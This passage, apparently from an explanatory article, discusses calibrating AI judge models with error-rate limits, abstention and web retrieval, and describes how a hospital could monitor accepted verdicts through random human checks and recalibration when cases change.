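With the error rate among accepted verdicts limited to 10 percent, SCOPE accepted between 25 and 98 percent of verdicts on three general chatbot benchmarks, and the average error rate never exceeded the limit. On a dataset about the safety of replies, it could accept only 14 and 20 percent of the verdicts from two small judges. People would have to decide the rest, and nearly one in ten of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

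The limit applies to the average error rate over many repetitions of the whole procedure. On the safety dataset, the error rate had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 percentage points across repetitions, so it was probably above 10 percent in many of them. A hospital that calibrates its judge once can't know whether its own error rate is above 10 percent.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a stricter calculation that aims to keep the error rate below the limit with 95 percent confidence. If the threshold is fixed in advance, 15 errors in 800 cases would support a limit of about 2.9 percent. But the researchers' software tries many thresholds on the same labelled cases and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts, so the choice may partly reflect luck. With a limit of 10 percent, correcting for this reduced the share of accepted verdicts on one set of trivia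 questions from 63 percent to 1 percent. The researchers consider this correction much too strict and use the uncorrected thresholds in their main results, where average error rates stayed within the limit.

If a judge is unsure whether an answer is correct, their system also searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again before abstaining. With a limit of 20 percent, this raised the share of verdicts that Qwen3 8B could settle from 7 to 82 percent on one set of questions and from 5 to 74 percent on another, HotpotQA. The same prompt with the results left blank reached 57 percent on HotpotQA, so the search results explain only part of the gain. A language model supplied the "correct" labels by comparing answers with a reference, so the limit is only as reliable as those labels.

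In normal use, the software searches only if the judge's first verdict is uncertain, so it can miss confident mistakes. One judge explained that the flag of Chad "is indeed a single solid green rectangle" and corrected itself only after seeing search results. The software would normally accept that verdict without searching if the judge assigned it a high enough probability.

Both methods count false alarms and missed hazards equally. The hospital could count only missed hazards and set a separate threshold for patients with high-risk treatments. With a limit of 2 percent, SCOPE's condition would require at least 50 accepted cases from that group without an error.

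### When future cases are different

These limits assume that future cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues tested a mismatch by setting SCOPE's threshold on one benchmark and applying it to another. With a limit of 10 percent, thresholds from an easier benchmark led to error rates of 15 to 20 percent on two harder ones. Thresholds from the harder benchmarks were too cautious on the easier one, with error rates of 4 to 7 percent. A hospital that calibrates on routine operations and then adds emergency patients would risk exceeding its error limit.

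Some changes do little harm. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months, the old and new top three pages had a Jaccard index of only 0.40 to 0.47, but average error rates stayed within the limit. The researchers still call for recalibration whenever the task, the judge or the model under test changes.

### Random checks of accepted cases

If people read only the cases where the judge's confidence is low, they won't notice when it starts making more mistakes with high confidence. The hospital should therefore also have them read a random sample of accepted cases.

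Suppose 1.9 percent of accepted cases are wrong when the system starts, and people check 100 random accepted cases each month. The hospital investigates if they find five or more errors. Even if the error rate didn't change, this would happen by chance in about 4 percent of months, or roughly once every two years. If the error rate rose to 6 percent, the check would detect it within one month 72 percent of the time, and within two months 92 percent of the time.

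As with the expert labels, reviewers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, so the hospital can mix the random cases with the uncertain ones. It can also add test briefs with a critical fact deleted, because 100 random cases will rarely include a severe error.

The share of cases in which the judge is uncertain can also warn of a problem, and measuring it requires no labels. If it rises from 20 to 30 percent, the patients, the records or the judge have probably changed. A steady share is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a judge can become less accurate without becoming less certain. When any of these checks indicates a problem, people should read every brief until the hospital has found the cause and set the threshold again.
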